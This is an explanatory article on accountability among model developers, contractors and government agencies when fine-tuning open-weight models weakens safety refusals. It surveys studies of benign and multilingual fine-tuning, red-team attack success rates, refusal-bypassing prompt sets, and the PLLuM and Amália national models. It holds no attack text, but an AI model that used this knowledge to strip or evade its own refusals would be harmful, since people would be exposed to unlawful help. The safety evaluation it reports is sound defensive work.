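# Who is accountable for safeguards when public agencies fine-tune open-weight models

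## The parties, the models and what a safeguard is

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Governments like these models because they can run them on their own machines, keep citizens' data in-house and train them further in the national language or the vocabulary of a particular office. That further training, called fine-tuning, can also weaken safeguards the original developer built in, including refusals of dangerous or unlawful requests. If this happens in a public service, several organisations have contributed to the result, and no single rule determines which of them should have noticed the fault, which must repair it and which must pay if someone is harmed.

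Suppose a ministry of social affairs wants an assistant on its website to explain housing benefit. It hires a software company, which downloads a model, trains it for an afternoon on a few thousand of the ministry's old letters and installs it on a government server. The assistant works as intended for months, until a visitor asks how to forge a payslip that a caseworker would accept and gets usable instructions. The original model would have refused. The company's training changed that by accident, and the ministry didn't know this could happen.

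### Who holds what

The *original developer* trained and released the model. The *contractor*, here the software company, adapted it and may also operate it. The *agency*, here the ministry, ordered the service, and its name is on the website. The *modifier* is whoever does the further training, often a contractor or research institute and sometimes an agency with its own engineers.

The developer knows what data went into the model and how it tested the refusals, but it loses control over later use once it releases the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, points out that a developer of open weights cannot see or moderate what users do with the model, and that taking the files off a download site does not remove copies already made. The developer in the example cannot repair the benefits assistant and probably does not know it exists.

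The contractor has the weights, picks the training data and can test the model before and after fine-tuning. It may know little about how the developer produced the model's refusals. It doesn't need to, because, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes, one can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and its builders need not know who will fine-tune it or for what. The ministry knows its claimants and how a bad answer would harm them. It writes the specification and can switch the service off, but it mostly sees a finished product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same split in regulated industries such as banking. It adds that the firms in the middle, which adapt the model for the setting where harm would occur, are often smaller and less technically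 capable than the developers.

### How a model comes to refuse

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the question about the payslip, a base model might produce instructions, a second question in the same style, or a forum reply telling the asker off, because nothing in its training singles out refusal as the right continuation. The developer then trains the base model on example conversations, and often on pairs of better and worse answers, until it becomes a *chat model*, which follows instructions. *Safety training* is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to refuse or deflect harmful requests. It adjusts the same parameters as the rest of training, so a chat model has no separate safety component that a contractor could set aside before starting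 work.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a small, chosen set of data, like the ministry's letters. *Continued pre-training* resumes training the model to predict words in a large body of raw text, and is a common way to improve its Bulgarian or Portuguese. A contractor with modest hardware will probably fine-tune with *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small supplement. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, they have 131,072 entries together, less than one per cent as many as W. Training so few entries may still have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

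### Three routes to a government model

The contractor in the example fine-tuned the developer's chat model, which initially refused harmful requests, and training on harmless letters weakened those refusals. This is common. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 138 versions of chat models fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 complied with at least ten percentage points more of the harmful test requests than the original models did. On this route the modifier removes a safeguard, quite possibly without noticing. The developer can point out that the model it released had the safeguard, although one might still ask it why harmless training weakened the refusals so easily.

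A modifier can also start from the base model, which has no safety training. The modifier then has to add whatever refusals the service needs, and is responsible if it adds none. The makers of Poland's PLLuM models and of Portugal's national model, Amália, did their own safety training in this way. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of Portuguese universities and institutes took EuroLLM-9B, an open European model, and reran the last phase of its pre-training with data that included 5.8 billion tokens (word fragments) from Portugal's web archive. They then did their own instruction training, with about 0.7 per cent of the data devoted to safety, and a round of preference training on 478,000 pairs of answers, some of them to harmful requests.

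Amália refuses harmful prompts reliably, at least on the team's tests. After instruction training, the attack success rate (the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer) was 1.9, 3.4 and 1.9 per cent on three sets of harmful prompts, about the same as for EuroLLM's own chat version. Preference training lowered the rates to 0.8, 1.4 and 0.9 per cent. These results may look slightly better than they should, because the classifier that graded the answers comes from the same family as the one that selected safety examples for training. They also don't measure how often Amália refuses harmless questions, since every prompt was harmful. The team also tested Gervásio, a Llama chat model fine-tuned for European Portuguese. It did slightly worse than the original Llama on all three sets (12.9 against 10.8 per cent on one of them), a difference that is in the expected direction but too small to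 prove much.

The remaining route is to merge two models. If they have the same architecture, their parameters match one to one, so a modifier can blend them, say 60 per cent of its newly trained model and 40 per cent of the developer's chat model, and get a working model with some traits of both. INSAIT's *Announcing BgGPT 3.0* describes merging the Bulgarian institute's own fine-tuned models with the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 3. A merged model can keep some of the developer's safety training, but the proportions of the blend don't show how much. A modifier that relies on that training without testing the merged model is assuming that it survived a process the developer never saw.

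A model described as "built on Llama" could have started from Llama-3.1-8B, which is a base model, or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the chat version. After an incident, an agency can't determine who dropped a safeguard unless it knows which of the two the contractor downloaded.

### Inside the model and around it

Safety training builds safeguards into the model's weights. Other safeguards are added outside the model, such as a filter on incoming requests or outgoing answers (often a second, smaller model), a limit on topics, or a person who reads the output before anyone acts on it. A developer that runs its model as an online service can supply both kinds and watch for abuse. A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards in its weights, so whoever runs the server has to supply the rest. In the payslip case, a decent output filter might have been enough, even though the model no longer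 refused.

How much it matters if fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends on these surroundings. The Spanish prime minister's office uses a fine-tuned version of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to summarise letters from citizens to the prime minister. The OECD's *CiudadanIA* (2026), an entry in the organisation's register of public AI initiatives, explains that the model runs on government machines because the letters contain personal information. Staff decide how to handle each letter, and citizens do not converse with the model, so a weakened refusal would do little damage. The faults that staff found in testing were invented details, omissions and respectful requests rendered as demands. The entry records no test of refusals and does not specify whether the team began from the base or the chat version.

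Amália is heading for uses with less human review, such as assistants on public portals, where there may be nobody between a citizen's question and the model's answer. Portugal launched it on 1 July 2026. By then it handled voice, images and video as well as the text covered by the published safety tests. The government's notice *AMALIA* (2026) lists assistants for public services and for the gov.pt portal among the uses under study. Jornal Económico's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais* (2026) reported the government's plan to bring the prototype to public service counters. Andrade's *Gonçalo Matias* (2026) reported that the minister Gonçalo Matias said in November that education, justice and defence were already using the model.

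### Answering for a safeguard and paying for it

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a safeguard. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats it as an arrangement in which somebody gives an account to a forum, such as a regulator, and the forum weighs the account and can impose consequences. These could include a penalty or an order to change the design. Liability is narrower, covering only the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. If nobody acts on the forging instructions, there may be no loss for anyone to claim, yet a parliament or an auditor may well want to know why a ministry's website gave them out. A contractor can also settle a claim without explaining what went wrong.

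Fine-tuning also complicates liability. Under a doctrine of US product liability law, the supplier of a component is, roughly, liable for harm only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product. The rule assumes that the component can still be distinguished from the product. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes this impossible, because nobody can separate the finished model into its original parts and attribute each behaviour to the party that produced it.

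That seems too pessimistic on one point for open-weight models. Copies of the original usually remain available, and anyone who has both versions can ask each one the payslip question. If the contractor kept its LoRA supplement as a separate file, it can also remove the supplement to restore the original model. The comparison shows whether the model refused before the contractor started work. It does not show whether a more careful developer would have made the refusal more robust, or whether a more careful contractor would have preserved it. Wang and colleagues are probably right that courts face long and expensive work on those questions.

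### The accountability horizon

To compare two versions, someone must have both and a reason to look for differences. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point along the chain beyond which a party cannot see. Each party generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn, but may know nothing about parties further along. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this makes risk assessment difficult, if not impossible, because a proper assessment requires knowing both how the developer made the model and how the service uses it, and in many cases no one knows both.

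The idea of a horizon was developed for AI services that a provider runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. Downloading the weights changes how much each party can see of the supply chain. The contractor can see more of what lies upstream because it can test the original model for as long as it likes, though it may still know little about the training data. The developer sees less, since a downloader need not be a customer, and may not know even who the next party is.

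The ministry also may not know what its own contractor has done or found. Reed and colleagues offer several explanations for this lack of visibility, and all of them fit the benefits assistant. The company may have discovered the weakened refusals and kept the test results confidential. It may never have tried a harmful request, and so have nothing to report. Or the problem may come from two choices combined, if the company leaves out an output filter because it trusts the model to refuse, but the fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. Neither the missing filter nor the fine-tuning looks alarming until the service is running.

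Instructions can stay hidden in the same way. Most assistants run with a system prompt, a text that the operator places before every conversation to set the model's role and limits. Several organisations in a chain can each add one. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each organisation can see only its own contribution. Public bodies face the same general problem. In Portugal, the Foundation for Science and Technology coordinates the scientific side of Amália, while the Agency for Technological Reform of the State coordinates its integration into the administration. What the researchers know about refusals therefore has to pass from one institution to the other before it can affect a decision about a service counter.

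Outsiders see even less. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance or otherwise deal with one another. But public documents leave out private deals, and the network is densest around the large model developers where the search began. Such a map is likely to show little about an agreement between a ministry and the small company that fine-tunes its model, and it might omit the agreement altogether.

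## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Researchers have put the same harmful requests to several hundred fine-tuned models and to the originals, all small enough to run on a single server. This line of work began in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues), which showed that even harmless training data can weaken a chat model's refusals. In that study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful answers on average after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

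### Harmless training on 138 models

Cao and colleagues took the position of a company that fine-tunes a chat model on a customer's harmless data, as the contractor does in the benefits example. They used eight chat models from five families, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA on 1,600 examples, in 200 steps of eight examples each. The team repeated every run with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. This produced 120 fine-tuned models, and the team made another 18 by training all the weights of two of the models. A LoRA run on a model with 30 billion parameters, including the test questions, needed only one data-centre graphics processor and took about half an hour.

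The training data came in two styles. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) are instruction-style datasets, which pair varied requests with direct answers. GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) are task-style datasets, which each contain only one kind of question.

The team then put 288 harmful requests to every model. Two other language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, labelled each answer as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture), compliance or incoherent text. Harmful compliance is the share of answers that Qwen labelled as compliance. Gemma's labels, used as a check, matched Qwen's on whether an answer complied for 98.7 per cent of the answers from LoRA models and 93.3 per cent of those from fully fine-tuned ones. The team counted refusal as weakened in the 84 models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least ten percentage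 points.

The figures by model, from Cao and colleagues, are these:

| Chat model and training | Harmful compliance of the original | Runs that weakened refusal | Harmful compliance in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
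| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LoRA | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 40.6–70.8% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all the harmful requests; afterward, it fulfilled between a third and three fifths of them. When asked how to rob a bank, the original model declined. After training on Alpaca it began a numbered plan, but after training on GSM8K it still declined. Ministral-8B already complied with about a quarter of the requests when Mistral released it. If a contractor fine-tunes Ministral and it becomes more compliant, the contractor has weakened a safeguard that was not strong to begin with, and Mistral would also have to account for the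 result.

The ten-point threshold was chosen for convenience. Of the 120 LoRA models, 74 would exceed a five-point threshold and 53 would exceed a fifteen-point one. A model can also stay under the ten-point threshold and still be a poor choice for a public website. One Gemma run ended at 15.3 per cent but counted as having kept its refusals because it had started at 7.3 per cent, a rise of eight points.

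The style of the data made a large difference. Across the seven models other than Qwen3-30B-A3B, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rises in compliance with harmful requests were 22, 22 and 15 points. Task-style data mostly left compliance within a few points of the original. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. A contractor therefore can't show that a dataset is safe just by describing its type. A ministry's letters to benefit claimants, turned into questions and answers, probably resemble Dolly more than GSM8K, but Cao and colleagues tested nothing like them.

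Small datasets offered little protection. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400 and 22 by the end. The ministry's few thousand letters far exceed 400 examples.

Compliance with harmful requests also varied by chance. When the team trained Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca three times, changing only the random seed, the resulting models complied with 10.1, 13.2 and 35.8 per cent of the harmful requests. This spread of about 26 points was the largest among the LoRA runs, where the median was 5. Among the fully fine-tuned models, Llama trained on Dolly ranged from 53.5 to 84.4 per cent. A safety test of one model is therefore much weaker evidence about other models produced by the same training process. If the contractor retrains the benefits assistant next spring to add new letters, the earlier test does not cover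 the new model, even if the training code is unchanged.

### The model still recognises the request

A model may refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but no longer acts on the difference. Both produce the same refusal rate, so Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to tell them apart.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an internal state. The team took the internal states of each original chat model for 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of request apart. They then froze the probe and applied it to the fine-tuned versions of that model. This tests whether the information that separates harmful from harmless requests is still present in its original form, whereas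 a new probe trained for each version could have found it even if fine-tuning had changed that form.

They read the states at two tokens. One is the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed everything the user asked. The other is the last token of the chat template, the fixed formatting text that follows the request and marks where the model's answer begins. The model computes the first word of its answer from the state at that token.

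To measure how well the probe separates the two kinds of request, the team used

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores

and divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original. A result of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation as it was. At the end of the request, the ratio lay between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including the Ministral version that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. For a harmful and a harmless request picked at random, the frozen probe gave the harmful one the higher score at least 99.8 per cent of the time.

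Just before the answer, however, the median ratio was 0.87 in the models that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened. In the weakened models, the gap between the averages had shrunk to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores had grown by a factor of 1.3. (Dividing 0.53 by 1.3 gives 0.41 rather than 0.38 because all of these figures are medians.) The gap had shrunk because the harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed where they were.

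The drift was also related to whether the model refused a given request. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the requests that a weakened model fulfilled were at about 0.39 just before the answer, and the ones it refused were at 0.62. At the end of the request, the fulfilled ones had still been at 0.95. In one Llama model trained on Alpaca, a request about tools for scraping email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. A request about stealing personal information stayed at 0.99, and the model refused. The relation is loose, though. A question about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still refused.

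Harmless fine-tuning seems to leave recognition intact and disturb the step from recognition to refusal. This is probably right, but the evidence has limits. A probe shows that information is available in a model, but the model may not be using it. The change just before the answer might cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them. Any fine-tuning disturbs that position somewhat, since a control probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost some of its separation there. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from new sources, the weakened models kept 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request, rather than all of it, and 0.46 just before the answer.

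A contractor could use the measurement as a quick check because it needs no generated answers and no judge. It ranks fine-tuned versions of one model fairly reliably by how much refusal they have lost, but it doesn't work across models, so an agency couldn't use it to compare two bids built on different models. Qwen3-32B kept more of its separation than any other model, yet its compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. Some Gemma versions kept less than half of their separation, and their compliance rose by 8 points or less.

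### Why the last step is fragile

One explanation comes from Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), who argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that developers often teach refusal as a stock phrase, which is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, about half of its answers began with the same words, "I cannot provide information". With 1,000 ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in about one answer in a hundred.

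The team then trained a model to answer harmful requests in different ways. It learned a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned to answer every harmful request with the same unrelated sentence. It learned more gradually to write answers explaining what was wrong with the particular request, but these survived later harmless training better. During training, the fixed refusal pushed on the model's output layer about eight times as hard as the request-specific answers did, and about as hard as the unrelated sentence. On this account, the model learns a habit of producing certain words that has little connection to the content of the request, and new training on helpful answers can displace that habit without changing the model's knowledge of harm.

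That explanation fits the probe results well, since the disturbance appears exactly where the answer begins, but it is still a hypothesis. The comparison of training pressure used only four prompts and did not separate the effects of an answer's length, wording and relevance. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why training on mathematics problems damaged OLMo's refusals but not those of most other models.

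If Zhang and colleagues are right, the original developer has some influence over how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning by others. It could train refusals that persist through more fine-tuning, or at least fine-tune its own model on harmless data before release and publish the effect on refusals. An agency could then choose between models partly on those results. At present, the contractor usually has to find out for itself how well the refusals hold up.

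### The language of training and the language of testing

Cao and colleagues used only English training data. A ministry in Lisbon or Athens would train in its own language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied that situation with 357 models in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,000 harmless instructions with answers, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them from English into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language, with three seeds, and varied the length and strength of training.

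The team tested every model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests on 44 topics ranging from terrorism to medical advice from an unqualified source. Each model received the requests in English and in the language of its training, and native speakers corrected the translations. An automatic judge classified whether the model had complied with each request.

The contrast was sharpest in Gemma-3-4B, the same family and size of model that the Spanish prime minister's office adapted for its letters. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original did. Its compliance with harmful requests in English hardly changed after English training and generally fell after training in the other languages. A developer who tested only in English could have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

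A fourfold rise may be less serious than it sounds, because models often start from a lower rate in languages other than English. In the published results for the smaller Gemma-3-1B, fine-tuning on Portuguese data with a gentle training setting raised harmful compliance from 30.2 to 36.8 per cent in English and from 17.7 to 42.5 per cent in Portuguese. With the stronger setting used in the main experiments, the rates reached 72.0 per cent in English and 60.3 per cent in Portuguese.

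In other models, harmful compliance fell, or rose in one language and fell in another. After Llama-3.2-1B was trained in Hindi with the stronger setting, its rate rose from 34.5 to 50.5 per cent in English and fell from 23.0 to 13.7 per cent in Hindi. The rate for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the six, fell from 42.3 to 4.8 per cent in Hindi. Qwen3-0.6B also became worse at following harmless instructions, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged it rather than made it safer. Some models that they trained for five passes over the data complied with no harmful requests, probably for the same reason. A low rate of harmful compliance is an improvement only if the model still answers ordinary questions.

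In a smaller check on larger models, Llama-3.1-8B again complied more after fine-tuning when tested in English, while Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less. Cao and colleagues instead found large rises in compliance in Qwen models of the same sizes. The two teams used different training data and different test requests. SORRY-Bench includes many borderline topics on which Qwen models comply readily before fine-tuning, so their compliance has more room to fall. This may explain the conflict, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle it. The direction of the change seems to depend on the combination of model, data and test.

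A contractor's assurance that a model has kept its general abilities, or that training barely altered it, is weak evidence that its refusals are intact. Hawkins and colleagues gave every model a short test of general knowledge and found no consistent relation between the change in that score and the change in compliance with harmful requests. In five of the six models, training in English shifted the internal states that separate harmful from harmless prompts more than training in any other language did, yet the English-trained versions often behaved most like the original.

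The results are least reliable for languages with little training data. Reviewers found 17 per cent of a sample of the Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2 per cent for any other language. The team also translated the models' answers into English before judging them. About a quarter of those translations from Irish and Tagalog were inaccurate, compared with 6 per cent from Portuguese.

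### National models beside their relatives

A national language model usually goes through far more training than a thousand examples, which leaves more opportunities to lose or omit safeguards.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models with Meta's Llama3-8B, which both are based on. Typhoon comes from the Thai company SCBX, and the Nordic model from AI Sweden, a national research centre. The team combined ten harmful requests with 75 texts meant to stop a model from refusing, giving 750 prompts. Llama3-8B produced harmful output for 15.6 per cent of them, Typhoon for 34.0 per cent and the Nordic model for 70.8 per cent. Without the added texts, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to none of the ten requests, Typhoon to one and the Nordic model to five.

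These results do not prove that national adaptation destroys safeguards, because a comparison of finished models cannot show whether adaptation removed a safeguard or the model never had one. The latter would be true if a team began with Llama's base version. Weak refusals also occur in models that are not national adaptations of another developer's model. Ministral-8B, which Mistral trained itself, failed on 73.6 per cent of the same prompts. All 750 prompts come from only ten requests, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the number of prompts suggests.

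*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on prompts written or adapted for Indonesian conditions. Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 36.7 per cent of the main set, the worst result of the ten. SeaLLMs-v3, also a regional model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.5 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for GPT-4o. The rate was 19.3 per cent for SahabatAI, an Indonesian model made by further pre-training Google's Gemma 2, according to its file name, and 5.2 per cent for Google's own chat version of Gemma 2.

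"Unsafe" answers here include misinformation, insults to a religion and supernatural claims presented as established fact, as well as answers to requests that a model should refuse. Sailor2 did especially badly on misinformation. GPT-4o was the only judge of the answers, including its own. Even so, the regional models' results vary enough to show that adapting a model for a region need not make it unsafe. Portugal's Amália also supports this conclusion. Its makers did their own safety training, and the model matched the original developer's chat model on their tests.

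The Indonesian results also varied widely with the language used. SahabatAI gave unsafe answers to 13.6 per cent of prompts in formal Indonesian, 19.8 per cent in colloquial Indonesian and 34.8 per cent in Sundanese, a language of western Java. The 500 prompts differed only in translation. Officials tend to write test questions in the formal language of the administration, which citizens may not use.

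### How steady the scores are

Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council set out to study how to prevent this kind of damage, but they could not get stable measurements of it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using five random seeds for each combination, and tested the results with the English version of SORRY-Bench. The largest variation was in Llama after four passes over Dolly, which complied with 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Changing the seed, a setting few people would think to record, made a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

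Retesting the same model also changed its score. Most chat services add some randomness to word choice, so the same question can get different answers. When the team asked one fine-tuned Llama model twice for abuse aimed at Asian students, it criticized the user for xenophobia one time and wrote the abuse the other. Repeated scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so fine-tuning made the models harder to measure as well as more compliant.

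This study describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions. If the team used those, the rise in harmful answers would reflect the models learning to answer any prompt, rather than losing safety training, which base models don't have. The instability is worth knowing about in either case.

The same team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service, and its harmfulness score went down. A safety evaluation appeared in OpenAI's training log, and Fraser and colleagues infer that the company adds protections during or after fine-tuning, though OpenAI doesn't disclose what they are. Partway through, OpenAI flagged the team's account, apparently because some test questions asked for political propaganda. A ministry that moves from a hosted model to an open-weight one has to arrange such checks itself or through its contractor, even if the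 specification doesn't mention them.

### What a public agency can infer

None of these experiments predicts how often the benefits assistant would explain how to forge a payslip. They cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. This matters less because agencies often choose small models. The Spanish office uses one with 4 billion parameters, and Amália has about 9 billion. The gap is more serious for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Cao and colleagues tried one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but left it out of their main results because instruction-style fine-tuning almost stopped it from reasoning, so its answers before and after were no longer comparable. A contractor who fine-tunes such a model could damage its reasoning as well as its refusals.

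The automatic judges are another weak point. Two judges that agree may share the same mistakes, and Cao and colleagues had no people check the labels. They also stopped each answer after 128 tokens and counted partial help as compliance, so their figures measure whether a model starts to help, not whether the help is any good. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a model asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law replied with a mild remark about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled. All of the tests also concern models without the filters and human checks that a well-built service would have.

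These are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they don't justify assuming that an agency's own model kept its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in most of the models that Cao and colleagues trained, often after a few hundred examples. Researchers have been publishing on this effect since 2023, so a specialist contractor can hardly call it unforeseeable. The ministry has a better excuse the first time it happens, provided that it asked how fine-tuning would affect refusals.

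The ministry's testing requirements matter because a contractor can test a model and learn very little. Suppose the contractor puts ten harmful questions to the finished assistant in English. An assistant that complies with one such request in ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of refusing all ten. In tests by Chae and colleagues, Llama3-8B refused all ten plain requests but failed on 15.6 per cent of the disguised ones. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a hundred, the contractor would need about 300 independent questions without a single failure. That result would apply only to those weights and to questions of that kind in the language of the test.

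A more useful test would put the same questions to the original model and to the exact version that will be deployed, several times each, with the randomness settings the public will get. It would include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as what happens to someone who submits a forged payslip, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. The contractor holds both sets of weights and decides when to retrain, so it can run these tests and is the natural party to be accountable for running them. But it may not know what languages and spelling claimants use when they write to the ministry, or what state of mind they are in. The ministry has years of their letters and can draw the test questions from them.

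## Poland's PLLuM: a ministry's model tested before and after safety training

Poland has published a similar comparison for models that its government commissioned. PLLuM, short for Polish Large Language Model, is a family of open-weight models that Polish research institutes adapted from American and French ones for the Ministry of Digital Affairs. In *PLLuM*, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) found that the first generation of models gave unsafe answers to more than 70 per cent of 18,656 harmful prompts in Polish before safety training, and to about 1 per cent afterwards. The ministry offers both versions for download, and a chatbot in the state's mobile app runs on a PLLuM model.

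### Who did what

The ministry paid about PLN 14.5 million (3.4 million euros) for the first phase under a January 2024 contract. Wrocław University of Science and Technology led a consortium of six institutions. The others were NASK, a state research institute for IT and cybersecurity; the National Information Processing Institute; the University of Łódź; and two institutes of the Polish Academy of Sciences, for computer science and for Slavic studies. The consortium released the first models early in 2025. Radio Kielce reported that the ministry owns the results and controls PLLuM's development. The models are on the ministry's own account on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

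In 2025 the ministry replaced this consortium with a larger one, HIVE AI, led by NASK. NASK's *Supporting Public Administration* puts the ministry's grant at just under PLN 19 million. The six institutions stayed, and two joined them. Cyfronet, a supercomputing centre in Kraków, supplies computing power. COI, the government's IT centre, has the job of implementing the model for civil servants and in mObywatel, the app in which Poles keep their digital identity cards, according to NASK's *Polish language model PLLuM is available*.

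The original developers are Meta (Llama 3.1) and the French company Mistral (Mistral Nemo and Mixtral). Neither appears among the project's partners.

Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs would struggle to claim that it saw only a finished product, as the ministry in the benefits example could. It funds, owns and publishes the PLLuM models, and it put one of them into its own app. Model security was also one of the seven tasks in the first project.

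### From base model to chat model

The team first tried to train a model from scratch on Polish text. The model wrote good Polish but made up a great deal, probably because the team had fewer than 200 billion tokens and leading models train on trillions. The team therefore continued pre-training existing models, using either a full corpus of roughly 140 billion tokens or only the 30 billion or so with open licences. Models trained on the full corpus have "nc", for non-commercial, in their names.

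Every first-generation model that the ministry published was built on a developer's base model: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407 or Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1. After continued pre-training, instruction tuning on 57,940 examples of requests and answers produced the PLLuM "instruct" versions. Preference training then turned these into the "chat" versions.

Meta uses "Instruct" for its finished chat model, but Llama-PLLuM-8B-instruct has not yet had the training stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. An official who knows Meta's naming could easily pick the wrong PLLuM model.

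For the preference training, 33 annotators wrote most of the prompts, and several open-weight models supplied competing answers. Annotators ranked four answers at a time and could write a better one if all four were poor. Only specially trained staff at NASK handled the harmful and controversial prompts. By October 2024 this work had produced 57,374 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The main training method was ORPO, which trains the model on the preferred answer as an ordinary example and adds a penalty that grows as the rejected answer becomes more likely relative to the preferred one. In early trials, ORPO made models safer than two rival methods did. Models trained on English preference data were competitive on safety but wrote unnatural Polish, so the PLLuM team used its own Polish pairs.

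In this procedure, annotators ranked answers mainly by correctness and helpfulness, and considered safety only when answers were otherwise close. Kocoń and colleagues credit the improvement in safety to extensive adversarial training at this stage, but their account of the rankings doesn't fully explain how the model learned to refuse so consistently. Another government that followed the published procedure might not get the same result.

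### The test

The team also measured false refusal, the share of 9,724 harmless prompts that the model declined. Each cell below gives attack success on the harmful prompts, then false refusal, in per cent, as Kocoń and colleagues report them.

| Model family | Developer's chat model | PLLuM "instruct" | PLLuM "chat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.66 / 0.86 | 78.60 / 1.20 | 0.76 / 5.27 |
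| Mistral Nemo, 12B (nc) | 21.85 / 0.62 | 77.61 / 0.62 | 1.03 / 3.31 |
| Mixtral, 8x7B (nc) | 31.86 / 0.59 | 70.63 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 8.69 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 22.27 / 0.36 | 70.69 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 5.22 |

For the 8B family, this means Meta's chat model gave about 3,700 unsafe answers, the PLLuM instruct version about 14,700 and the PLLuM chat version about 140. Size made little difference, since the 70B instruct version has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B one and still failed on seven prompts in ten.

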